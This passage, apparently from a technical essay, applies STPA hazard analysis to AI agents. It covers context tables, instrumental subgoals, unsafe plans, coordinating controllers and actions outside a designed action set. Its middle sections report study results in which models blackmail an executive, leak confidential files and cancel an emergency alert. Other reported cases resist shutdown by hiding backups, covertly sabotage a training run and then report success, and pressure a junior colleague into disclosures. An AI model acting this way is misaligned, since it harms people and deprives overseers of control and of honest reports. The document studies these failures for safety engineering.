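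The first remedy is abstraction. A train emergency may involve fire, smoke or toxic gas, but the door controller only needs to know whether people have to get out, so Thomas uses one variable for all of them. Similarly, the door controller only needs to know whether the train's speed is zero or nonzero. The values still have to cover every possibility, so a variable for door position needs a value for "partially open" as well as "open" and "closed".

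Contexts can be too abstract to be useful. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a UCA in which an engineer shuts down an AI model that is "operating normally". "Normally" and "not normally" cover every possibility, but deciding which one applies is the difficult part of overseeing such a model. An engineer can't act on the resulting constraint without a definition of normal operation.

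A second remedy is to merge rows that differ only in variables that don't affect the judgment, as in the door table, where six rows cover 16 contexts. A single rule can also fill in many rows. For example, the rule that closing the steam valve always risks overheating when the other cooling is inadequate fills in eight. According to Thomas, a few easily understood rules have been enough for tables with hundreds of rows. A program can then check for rules that contradict each other and rows that no rule covers.

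For still larger tables, Thomas has a program generate the details. Engineers judge a small table with variables such as "train stopped" and separately define how the controller infers each variable from its sensors. The program substitutes these definitions into the small table and simplifies the result, so nobody has to read the huge intermediate table.

Sampling the table's rows is a more drastic remedy. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) proposes this for large and complex software, using *t*-way combinatorial testing. With *t* = 2, the program picks rows so that every pair of values for any two variables appears in at least one row. Ten three-valued variables then need fewer than 20 rows.

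A pairwise table leaves out some contexts. For example, opening the train doors is hazardous when the train is stopped, there is no emergency and the train is away from a platform. This UCA depends on all three values, and a pairwise table will contain every pair of them but may not have a row with all three. Merging and rules avoid this problem because they keep every context in the table.

### Tools that fill in the tables

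Several programs automate the clerical work. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* describes PASTA, which supports context tables with one table for each control action and one column for each variable. *XSTAMPP 2.0* presents another program, which generates the tables with a combinatorial testing algorithm. The program then translates the resulting safety requirements into temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time, so that engineers can check a design against them. These programs can combine variables, but someone has to supply them first.

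Language models might help with that part. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the search for UCAs as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise, and a language model has been trained on descriptions of far more systems than any one analyst has read about. Studies so far have mostly measured how many of a model's suggestions are good, rather than whether it helps with that part.

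Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of the aircraft brake system, together with losses, hazards and sample UCAs, and asked for 50 more. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of them correct and useful, six correct but useless and five incorrect. In some earlier experiments, about half of the outputs or fewer were correct. But the handbook is public, so the model may have seen the example in training. The prompt also fixed the number of UCAs, and nobody counted how many real ones were missing.

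In the method from *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the model must fill each slot with a UCA or explain why none applies. The model can't skip a type, which Tetteh and colleagues call "completeness by construction".

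This guarantees less than a context table would, because it has no slot for each context. A model that writes "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" has filled the "provided" slot for braking, and the slot structure doesn't require it to list other contexts in which braking would be hazardous.

On three conventional systems (emergency braking in a car, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), the five language models produced between 45 and 183 UCAs per system. Part of the gap may come from the control structures, since a model that lists more control actions has more places to look for UCAs. The model with the fewest UCAs must have missed some, or the one with the most must have padded its list, but we can't tell which from the counts. No safety engineers analyzed the same systems for comparison. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Tetteh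 and colleagues are cautious about the output, and one of the tool's checks rejects any analysis that is described in its text as "complete".

One of their experiments is more relevant to missing variables. The tool analyzed a second AI system, which reviews code and decides whether changes may go live. The system's description did not mention attacks hidden in submitted text, yet the tool's analysis included a requirement that the reviewer treat such text as untrusted. This suggests that a language model can add a relevant condition that the engineers left out, but the evidence is weak because the tool's prompt already contained a general principle about resisting such attacks.

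*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* also promises completeness. In its method, a program lists every path along which a UCA could spread through the control structure, and a language model then judges whether each path is plausible. To keep the list manageable, the program follows only one path at a time, so the list leaves out combinations of paths, although the paper acknowledges that a real UCA may affect several components at once.

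### Is the generated list a superset?

Thomas first claimed in the 2012 report, and again in the dissertation, that the rows generated in step 4 include every real hazardous control action. The engineers' remaining job is "essentially a trimming exercise", in which they remove harmless rows and never have to add any.

Suppose that giving or withholding a command in some true state of the world leads to a hazard. If the controller and the command are on the list, and each variable has a value that fits the state, then the state matches exactly one row of the context table, so the unsafe control action is among the candidates.

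Every condition in this argument can fail. A command that nobody listed has no table. A partially open door matches no row if the only values are "open" and "closed". A missing hazard leads the engineers to strike out a row they should have kept, as with the passengers who miss their stop.

A missing variable doesn't remove any row either, but it makes each row cover more states. In a table with no variables, the single row "the agent sends a message" covers every harmful message the agent could send. The list then includes every unsafe control action but is too broad to be useful, and analysts lose unsafe cases when they trim it.

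In the steam valve example, without the variable for other cooling systems, the table has eight rows, and seven of them contain a rupture or leak. Engineers who assume that the other systems work will judge closing the valve safe in all seven, so they will strike out the UCA of closing the valve when nothing else can cool the reactor. Thomas tells analysts not to assume that other defenses are intact.

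Engineers who follow that advice would mark both closing and not closing as hazardous in all seven rows. The conflict check would then fail almost everywhere, and someone would probably ask what the right answer depends on. An unexpected conflict can therefore indicate a missing variable. But to mark the rows correctly, the engineers must already have considered that the other cooling systems could fail. Worst-case judgment protects them only from optimism about things they have thought of.

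The central question is therefore where the variables come from, and Thomas's wording on this changed. He described them as "referenced in" the hazards in the 2012 report and as "relevant to" the hazards in the dissertation. An analyst could apply the first version almost mechanically, by underlining words in the hazard list, but this would not have worked for the steam valve. Its hazards are a release of radioactive material, an overheated reactor, equipment operated beyond its limits and a shutdown. None of them mentions a steam generator tube, a feedwater pipe or a backup cooling system. Thomas found those variables by considering what the valve is for.

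The second version is the right one, but it makes the superset claim close to circular. The table will contain every hazardous context if the analyst has found every variable relevant to the hazards. Thomas grants that the method is fallible and relies on the user to identify the variables and values. The defense is that no method can avoid this task, and that it is better to do it openly, with a list that others can check. That seems correct, because a reviewer can notice that weather is missing from four column headings much more easily than from a page of UCAs that somebody thought up one at a time.

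Context tables work less well for the billing agent. The hazard "outsiders can read customer records" depends on where copies of the records exist and who can open each one. An engineer can't list all of those copies and readers the way they could list all the pipes that enter a steam generator. Some variables also have to describe the agent's own past actions, such as how many reminders it has sent.

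### What a learned controller adds

A learned controller's behavior may depend on inputs that aren't part of any hazard description. Suppose the billing agent normally refuses to send customer records to outside addresses, but sends them when the ticket contains the word "urgent". Nobody would derive a variable for that word from the company's three hazards.

The table doesn't need one, because sending customer records outside the company exposes them regardless of the ticket's wording. The word affects only whether the agent issues the command. The row "message contains customer records, recipient is outside the company" covers the UCA whether or not the word appears.

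A missing variable can therefore hide a UCA, or it can hide only the cause of one:

| Missing variable | What it affects | What the analyst misses |
|---|---|---|
| State of the other cooling systems | Whether closing the steam valve is hazardous | A UCA |
| Delay in the wheel-speed signal | Whether Autobrake brakes in time | A cause |
| Who can read the test log | Whether running the tests exposes customer records | A UCA |
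| The word "urgent" in a ticket | Whether the billing agent sends the records | A cause |

Some variables can be both context and cause. Water on a runway lengthens the distance an aircraft needs to stop, so it belongs in the context table. It can also be a cause, because hydroplaning can keep Autobrake from registering the touchdown.

The distinction matches how STPA divides the analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), for example, does not try to establish causes at the UCA stage. Odd triggers in a neural network therefore complicate step four, the scenario stage, but they are no objection to context tables themselves. Users of STPA already felt they had less support at that stage. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that the UCA process works well while the scenario process "feels ad-hoc".

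*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in automated driving. It uses STPA to find circumstances that trigger hazardous behavior in cars without any component failing, and records them as causes in loss scenarios. It warns that an analysis could miss many of these triggers if it considers only weaknesses that engineers already know about. With a learned controller, most of the weaknesses may be unknown when the analysis starts.

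How much a hidden cause matters depends on the remedy. If the company's mail server blocks every outgoing message that contains customer records, the engineers need to know only the UCA, not that the word "urgent" triggers it, but the server has to recognize the records. If they retrain the agent instead, they may train it on hundreds of ordinary tickets, none of which contain the word.

A goal-directed controller creates a problem for the table itself. Engineers leave out variables that rarely change, which is usually sensible. Suppose the agent's Run Tests command has a setting for who can read the test log, and everyone at the company has always left it on "internal". The engineers judge the command by its effect on the payment servers, so their only variable is the time of day, and they strike out the row for tests at night.

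Then the agent gets a ticket asking it to show an outside contractor, who has no access to the company's systems, why a test fails. The agent selects actions for their effect, so it runs the tests at night with the log set to "public", and the log contains customer records. Running tests is in its designed action set, and the hazard was on the list. The setting had always been relevant to that hazard, but it made no difference until a controller had a reason to change it. Engineers analyzing such a controller should therefore check the settings and conditions it could change, including those that have never varied.

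A context table can also give false confidence in testing. One test for each of the sixteen rows might be enough for a simple door program that reads only the four variables. But a learned controller can act safely in one test and unsafely in another from the same row. For example, the billing agent could pass a test in the row for customer records and outside recipients, and still send the records the next day because a ticket was urgent.

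## Do instrumental subgoals produce hazards that no single action shows?

The billing agent set a test log to "public" because the setting helped it close one ticket. Wider permissions, more computing time and staying switched on would help it close almost any ticket. Subgoals like these, which an agent pursues because they help with many goals, are called instrumental subgoals. An agent may reach one through a series of steps that each look harmless on their own, so plans are the most serious candidate for a fifth type of UCA.

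### Why different goals favor the same subgoals

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any advanced goal-seeking system will try to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers counteract the tendency. For example, a chess program can't win games after someone unplugs it, so a sufficiently capable program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay plugged in, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

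The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Certain subgoals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's categories: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers added optionality, which means reaching states that keep many future goals achievable.

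Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between states, and a reward function gives each state a number. They define the power of a state *s* as roughly the reward that an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a reward function drawn at random, *V\**(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onward under *R*, and E is the average over the draws. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward of the current state because the agent can no longer influence it.

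Power is useful for most goals, as a small example shows. Suppose the billing agent can either let the company switch it off or stay on and bring about any one of three lasting outcomes. If a goal gives these four endings different values, those values can be arranged in 24 ways. Being switched off is best in six of the arrangements, and staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues show more generally that if the outcomes available after one choice include a copy of everything available after another, the first choice is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent in at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function.

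The theorem assumes an optimal agent that cares only about states, and it counts every rearrangement equally. Trained agents aren't optimal, and their goals aren't chosen at random. If a developer successfully trains an agent to value being switched off on command, it doesn't matter that 18 other rearrangements would favor staying on.

Several philosophers think people have drawn too much from such results. According to *The Veto Variable*, Gallow argues that randomly selected desires only bias an agent toward particular choices and don't guarantee them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic but finds that in many situations,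 no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. For example, database access and extra computing time each let an agent do things the other doesn't. The prediction that agents will pursue power becomes more reliable when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

These objections matter less for STPA than for forecasts, because STPA is a worst-case method. Analysts use it to identify which commands would be hazardous, regardless of how likely the controller is to issue them. Convergence still helps them decide where to look. They often can't tell which outcome a learned controller pursues, but they can list what would help with most outcomes, then add context variables for the controller's permissions, its budget and whether anyone can still stop it. Even a slight bias toward such subgoals would justify adding those variables.

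### The case for an unsafe plan

Each of the four types describes one command, but an engineer could approve every command in a plan and still object to the plan as a whole. Auditors know this problem from employees who can both add suppliers to the books and pay invoices. Either permission alone poses little danger, but together they let an employee invent a supplier and pay it. On this view, STPA needs a fifth type, the unsafe plan.

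The reconstructed proof implies that a plan ending in a hazard doesn't need its own type of UCA. Some step in the plan was the first to make the run unrecoverable, and that step is the UCA. The earlier steps are part of its context, which Leveson and Thomas allow to include previous actions.

The reply is correct, but it depends on somebody putting the earlier steps into the context.

### Two requests for permission

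Suppose the company has tightened its rules. The billing agent can no longer read the customer database, and the message system delivers the agent's messages only inside the company. The agent may request either permission, and the developer usually grants requests that come with a sensible reason. On Monday, the agent requests database access to investigate duplicate invoices. On Thursday, it requests permission to message people outside the company so it can answer a supplier. The developer grants both requests, and the agent can now send customer records to anyone.

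Engineers who judge the two requests separately will strike out both. Database access can't expose anything to outsiders while all messages stay inside the company, and outside messaging can't expose records that the agent is unable to read. Each judgment assumes that the agent lacks the other permission. A variable for the permissions it already holds removes the assumption:

| Request | Permissions already held | Hazardous if provided? |
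|---|---|---|
| Database access | None | No |
| Database access | Outside messaging | Yes |
| Outside messaging | None | No |
| Outside messaging | Database access | Yes |

Thursday's request is in the last row. The UCA is "The billing agent requests outside messaging when it already has database access", and its type is "provided". The developer could refuse the request, but STPA keeps a UCA even if somebody may catch it. Granting the request is also a UCA, with the developer as the controller.

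The table still does not cover the case where the agent sends both requests on Monday morning. It holds neither permission at the time, so both requests fall in harmless rows, but two developers might then each grant one. The variable should therefore be "permissions held or requested".

The wording of the hazard determines whether the method leads engineers to this variable. If the hazard is "the agent can both read customer records and send messages outside the company", the variable comes from the wording. But the company's original hazard was "outsiders can read customer records". Under that wording, the run is still recoverable after Thursday, because the agent could hold both permissions for years and never send a record. The UCA is then the message that exposes the records. That message is also of the "provided" type, so the classification holds, but the original wording gives engineers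 no reason to check which permissions the agent already has when it requests another.

The cause is the definition of "recoverable", which requires only that the controller has some safe way to continue. Engineers can read Autobrake's code to check whether it will continue safely. They have much less reason to expect this of a learned controller whose goal they don't know, so they should define some hazards by what the agent is able to do.

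Holding two permissions can be a hazard even if it harms nobody by itself. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a safety constraint that requires aircraft to stay a minimum distance apart. Two aircraft that come closer than this violate the constraint, even though they have not collided and their pilots may still steer away.

Such hazards can become numerous, since twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Engineers can reduce the work of checking these combinations by sorting permissions into classes by what they allow and forbidding certain pairs of classes, such as reading confidential data and reaching outsiders.

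### Blackmail by email

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment in which language models used a permitted action for what looks like an instrumental subgoal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 16 models from several companies the role of "Alex", an agent that oversees email at a fictional firm. Alex could read all the firm's email and send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive, Kyle, planned to replace Alex that afternoon and was having an affair.

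The researchers varied two conditions. In some runs, Alex faced replacement. In some, its instructions set a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the firm's new direction. A second scenario tested whether Alex would leak confidential blueprints to a rival that shared its goal, this time with a guarantee that nobody would replace it. The table gives results for six of the models, in percent of 100 runs each:

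| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

With neither condition present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model leaked a document.

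GPT-4.1's behavior fits the theory of instrumental subgoals well. It blackmailed Kyle when replacement would have defeated its assigned goal, but did not when it had no such goal. Claude Opus 4's behavior fits less well, because it blackmailed him in 86 percent of runs even when it had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic could not say how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the firm's interests, or suspicion of the setup.

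Claude Opus 4 also leaked the blueprints under all eight goals that Anthropic tried, at rates from 2 to 84 percent. The goals formed four pairs of opposites, but leaking served all of them because the researchers had the rival firm share the assigned goal in each case. The apparent convergence therefore reflects the experiment's design.

STPA can treat the blackmail as an ordinary unsafe control action. Sending email was in Alex's designed action set, and the unsafe action is a message that threatens to expose a private matter unless the recipient cancels a decision. The danger is visible in that one message, so no unsafe plan is needed to explain it. An analyst could still miss it if the hazard list is incomplete. For example, "Outsiders can read confidential data" does not cover an executive who makes decisions under threat.

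A more extreme scenario looks even more like a textbook UCA. Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and Alex could cancel the alert to the emergency services. The instructions said to cancel alerts only when they were certainly false. Seven of the ten models tested canceled the alert in more than half of their runs. Any context table for that command should contain the row "Cancel alert when a person is in danger."

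Anthropic lists several weaknesses of the experiments. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make Claude models misbehave, and they closed off harmless alternatives so that the models had to choose between failure and harm. The prompts also put information about the affair right next to information about the replacement, which may have made the models more likely to use the affair. Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was a test.

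A later explanation casts doubt on the instrumental reading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude's safety training had left a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. Misbehavior was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail. If they are right, some of the models may have produced the same UCA by imitating characters who protect themselves, without working out that self-protection would help them achieve their goals.

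*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, describes simpler tests of the same subgoal. In one, models received a series of math problems and, midway through, a request to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. The paper calls refusal to shut down a proxy for power-seeking. The goal of finishing the problems would be enough to explain the refusal, much as the goal of winning would lead Omohundro's chess program to resist being unplugged.

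### What newer models do

Developers have largely stopped newer Claude models from blackmailing in the original test. Kutasov and colleagues report a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had trained on similar dilemmas. But in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) add that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 percent.

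Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in more than a dozen models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In one simulation, an AI lab planned a training run that the model being tested had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials, 11 times covertly. In one of the covert cases, it put a file of zeros where the training program would look for its inputs, let the training run finish without its intended effect, and reported success. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, though many interfered openly.

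In another simulation, an operator told Gemini to shut down gracefully. The model first copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it hid another one elsewhere.

The best evidence for an unsafe plan comes from a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at an AI company. Atlas found test results suggesting that the company's public safety claim was misleading. Company leaders reviewed the matter and told it to stop. The system blocked its email to outside auditors. Atlas could read a channel shared with other labs but couldn't post there, while Jenny, a junior researcher, could. Atlas sent her a link to the evidence, told her that outsiders were relying on the claim, and offered her every document if she decided to act, while saying that it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. It eventually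 drafted an innocent-looking question, which she posted.

Lynch and colleagues could not build a reliable automated test for this behavior because it consists of "a sequence of individually reasonable disclosures" and emotional appeals. They could count only cases where a model itself sent confidential material outside. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of 20 runs, six models did once, and the other six never did.

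STPA can classify Atlas's behavior. Suppose the hazard is that outsiders learn confidential test results. In the worst case, Jenny posts them as soon as she has the link, so the UCA is sending her the link, which is of type "provided". But under the same worst-case assumption, sending test results to any colleague with an outside email account is also unsafe, and no company could work under that constraint. If engineers instead assume that colleagues keep secrets until somebody persuades them otherwise, the context has to include how far the agent has already persuaded Jenny, which nobody has a good way to measure.

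The existing types therefore already cover unsafe plans, so a fifth type is unnecessary. The timing and duration types are also covered by the others, but Thomas kept them because analysts find more when they consider them separately. A column for earlier commands that would make the current one hazardous could be worth adding for the same reason. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would help.

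The simulations are artificial, but the problem has also appeared outside them. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to reverse the decision. In September 2026, Moon reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI believes the industry has not solved such problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

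### Where a wrong goal belongs

A wrong goal belongs among the causes in step four, not among the UCAs, since an agent can have a wrong goal and never issue an unsafe command. It is hard to place among those causes because the handbook's three kinds of flaw in a control algorithm all presuppose that somebody specified the algorithm. The engineers of a learned controller instead specify a training procedure, which produces the rule for choosing actions.

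Some wrong goals still fit the handbook's causes:

- In the goal-conflict runs of Anthropic's experiment, the goal came from written instructions. An analyst could record it as an unsafe input from another controller, the person who wrote them.
- Kutasov and colleagues found that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. That had worked for chat assistants but not for agents. This resembles an algorithm that became inadequate because conditions changed.

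A goal that emerges from training without anyone intending it fits badly into the older procedure for step four. It fits better into Thomas's newer procedure, which lists a controller's goals among the causes. Thomas also designed the newer procedure so that analysts can check their scenarios for gaps.

Analysts can also move up one level in the control structure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) builds on the principle that safety problems arise from a loss of control in the whole structure, which includes the people who build and supervise an AI system. When the developer is the controller, the agent is the controlled process, and its goal is part of that process's true state. "The developer releases the agent when it pursues an outcome that nobody intended" is then a proper UCA, with the agent's goal as context rather than as a cause,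 which it would be if the agent were analyzed as the controller.

The context of an agent's own unsafe control actions should not include the agent's goal or its false beliefs. A constraint against requesting outside messaging "in order to leak records" would not cover an agent that makes the request for an innocent reason and later leaks the records by mistake. Nobody could enforce the constraint without knowing the agent's purpose.

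The two levels lead to different remedies. A rule against holding both permissions works whatever the agent's goal is. Retraining addresses the cause but depends on finding training data that works. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas, but its misbehavior rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

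### Several controllers at once

A plan can also span several controllers. Suppose the billing agent has database access and a release agent can send messages outside the company. Neither holds both permissions, so a table for either agent alone contains no hazardous request. But the billing agent can pass records to the release agent in an internal message, and the release agent can then send them outside the company. The definition of the hazard therefore has to cover what the two agents can do together.

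STPA's developers have long known that controllers can jointly endanger a system. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* discusses poor coordination among controllers as a cause of accidents. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) uses finished lists of UCAs to look for conflicts between controllers. The method's first application, to three driver assistance systems in a car, found conflicts that would have kept them from working together.

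Johnson, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), thought that existing methods gave analysts too little guidance on this point. Johnson's extension, STPA-Coordination, adds steps for examining how flawed coordination could lead to unsafe control, using four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination. Johnson applied it to the integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations and gained insights that the official hazard analysis had not provided. A companion method for investigating accidents, applied to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile, identified influences beyond those in the official reports.

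Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, changed the search for UCAs to look for unsafe combinations of control actions. Two controllers that can each give or withhold each of two commands produce 2⁴, or 16, combinations. For timing and duration, the method considers whether one controller starts or ends its command before the other starts or ends its own, which gives eight orders. The analyst then looks for contexts in which each combination is hazardous. An algorithm helps to manage the combinations, which multiply quickly.

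The procedure covers four kinds of problem found in teams, according to Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024): gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. With two agents at the billing company, they could look like this:

- **Gap:** Each agent leaves it to the other to warn about a double charge, so nobody sends the warning.
- **Overlap:** Both start a load test in the same hour. The servers could take either test, but not both.
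- **Transfer:** The billing agent hands over a running load test and stops watching it before the release agent takes charge.
- **Mismatch of authority:** Both agents treat the other as the one who must approve a release, and each takes silence for approval.

Ordinary STPA can find many of these problems. It analyzes each agent under worst-case assumptions about the others, so an agent's failure to give a warning already counts as an unsafe control action. A context table shows the overlap if it includes tests started by other agents.

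Analyzing one controller at a time cannot identify other combinations. Suppose two aircraft are about to collide, and each must either climb or descend. They pass safely if one climbs and the other descends, but collide if both do the same. An analyst who looks at one aircraft and assumes the worst about the other finds that neither command is safe. The run then counts as unrecoverable before that aircraft does anything, so the reconstructed proof does not apply to it. If the analyst treats the two aircraft as one controller, the run is recoverable, and the unsafe action is the pair of matching commands. Kopeikin and colleagues use ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that coordinates such maneuvers between aircraft, as an example.

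Kopeikin tested the full method, STPA-Teaming, on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the system had missed. This is evidence that analyzing teams helps, though a second analysis of any system might find something new. The added factors were causes of unsafe combinations, and none was a new type of UCA.

These methods therefore apply the four types to combinations of commands as well as to single commands. Kopeikin and colleagues build every combination from commands that team members give, withhold, start or end. The same proof applies once the analyst treats the team as a single controller.

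Goal-directed controllers make it harder to decide which ones belong to the team. Engineers may count an AI model that reviews another agent's work as an independent safeguard. Lynch and colleagues had Claude models label transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 percent of cases. The rate fell to 17 percent when it was told the training consequence was the reverse. Lynch and colleagues note that a research agent could sabotage a training run and a reviewer with the same objection could then fail to report it. The two models would not have to communicate for this to happen, though Lynch and colleagues observed the two failures only separately.

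Membership can also change while the system runs. Jenny became part of Atlas's team only after Atlas had lost its own routes to the outside. Kopeikin and colleagues include changing membership among the nine features of collaboration that an analyst should consider, so their method allows for this case. But the analyst would still have to think of the possibility that a hesitant junior researcher could become part of how the agent controls an outside channel.

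## What happens when an agent acts outside its designed action set?

A train's door controller has four commands: open the doors, stop opening them, close them and stop closing them. The door motor accepts nothing else, so an analyst who lists those four has listed everything the controller can do. The billing agent's designed action set also has four actions: read files, run tests, request permissions and send messages. But if the Run Tests command accepts a short setup script, which the test server executes before the tests start, the agent can do almost anything that a program on that server could do, even though those things aren't in its designed action set.

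### Why an unlisted action has no row

In Thomas's formal scheme, the analyst takes each controller's commands from the control structure, and a program generates the table by combining only those commands with contexts. Analysts who work without the formal scheme have the same limit. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes the step as considering the four types "for every control action". If "uploads test data" is not among the control actions, nobody asks whether doing it, withholding it, mistiming it or prolonging it would be hazardous. Thomas's promise that engineers need only trim the generated list therefore doesn't cover commands missing from the control structure.

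Later steps may not catch the omission either. Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistaking a command for feedback does little harm, because the analyst will find the same problems when examining the feedback in step four. But the analyst can do this only because the diagram includes the arrow, even though it is mislabeled, and an action missing from the diagram has no arrow to examine.

The reconstructed proof fails at the same point. Let *A* be the designed action set and *A′* the set of everything the agent can do. Suppose the agent's setup script uploads the test data, which include customer records, to a public website. The upload makes a recoverable run unrecoverable, so the agent made the decisive move. But the upload is in *A′*, not *A*. The analyst listed only Run Tests and judged it by its load on the payment servers, so the table counts it as harmless at a quiet hour.

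Treating everything outside *A* as part of the environment does not save the proof. Step 3 is then true again, but the environment may upload the records at any moment. No plan made up of listed commands can prevent that, so no history is recoverable and the proof does not apply to any run.

The classification still applies because the agent either uploads the records or it doesn't, so the upload is a UCA of the "provided" type. The four types are exhaustive for *A′*, but the analyst's table covers only the actions in *A*.

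### Commands that no engineer would include

Leveson and Thomas make a related assumption when they explain why every UCA needs a context. If a command were always unsafe, they write, "the engineers would never include it in the system design". This is reasonable for a brake unit, because somebody had to specify, build and test each command and would have noticed one that had no safe use.

When engineers give an agent a general tool, they no longer decide on each command. Giving it a command line is a single decision that allows every instruction the machine accepts. No engineer would give the billing agent a button labeled "publish the customer records", but the setup script lets it do the same thing. The handbook's remark is still true of what engineers deliberately design, but it covers little of what the controller can do.

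*AutoSpec* (2026), which presents a method for developing safety rules for agents, defines an action as a tool from a fixed set together with the arguments the agent passes to it. The arguments may be any text the tool accepts, so limiting the tools does not fully limit the actions. In one of the paper's examples, a session in which an agent deletes a folder of login keys is unsafe, while a session that only reads files is safe. An agent with a command line could do both with the same tool.

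### Three different gaps

Agents can surprise an analyst in three ways that call for different repairs:

| What happens | Example | What the analyst's table contains |
|---|---|---|
| A listed action serves an unforeseen purpose | Other agents can read the billing agent's permission requests, so it uses the requests to pass them notes | Rows for the action, but no variable for who reads the requests |
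| The agent reaches an unlisted action through a general tool | A setup script uploads the test data to a public website | No row for the upload |
| An effect occurs that is no command at all | The agent's long calculations heat the server room until the payment servers slow down | No row, and no command to put in one |

Whether an action is unlisted, or listed but used for an unforeseen purpose, depends on how the analyst words the list. If the analyst had listed "runs any code on the test server", the upload would be a listed action with an unforeseen purpose. An analyst can therefore cover an unlisted action by wording the list more broadly, but its purpose will still be unforeseen.

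Physical effects are harder to include by renaming. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure "does not typically capture purely physical or geometric relationships", and give as examples the distance between components and the spread of fire. They also distinguish control from mere influence, since a controller always issues a command to achieve a goal. The heat in the server room serves no goal. If it comes from a load test, the analyst can still add the room's temperature to the context of Run Tests. If it comes from the agent's calculations, the agent may have issued no command, in which case the analyst has to either list "keeps calculating" as an action or record the heat in step four as a hazard that arises without a UCA.

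### A circuit that worked as a radio

An older experiment shows how easily a designer's list can omit a physical effect. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes Layzell's attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Designers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one because large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip.

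An evolutionary algorithm tried ways to connect ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. It scored each circuit by its measured output and bred new circuits from the best ones. Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

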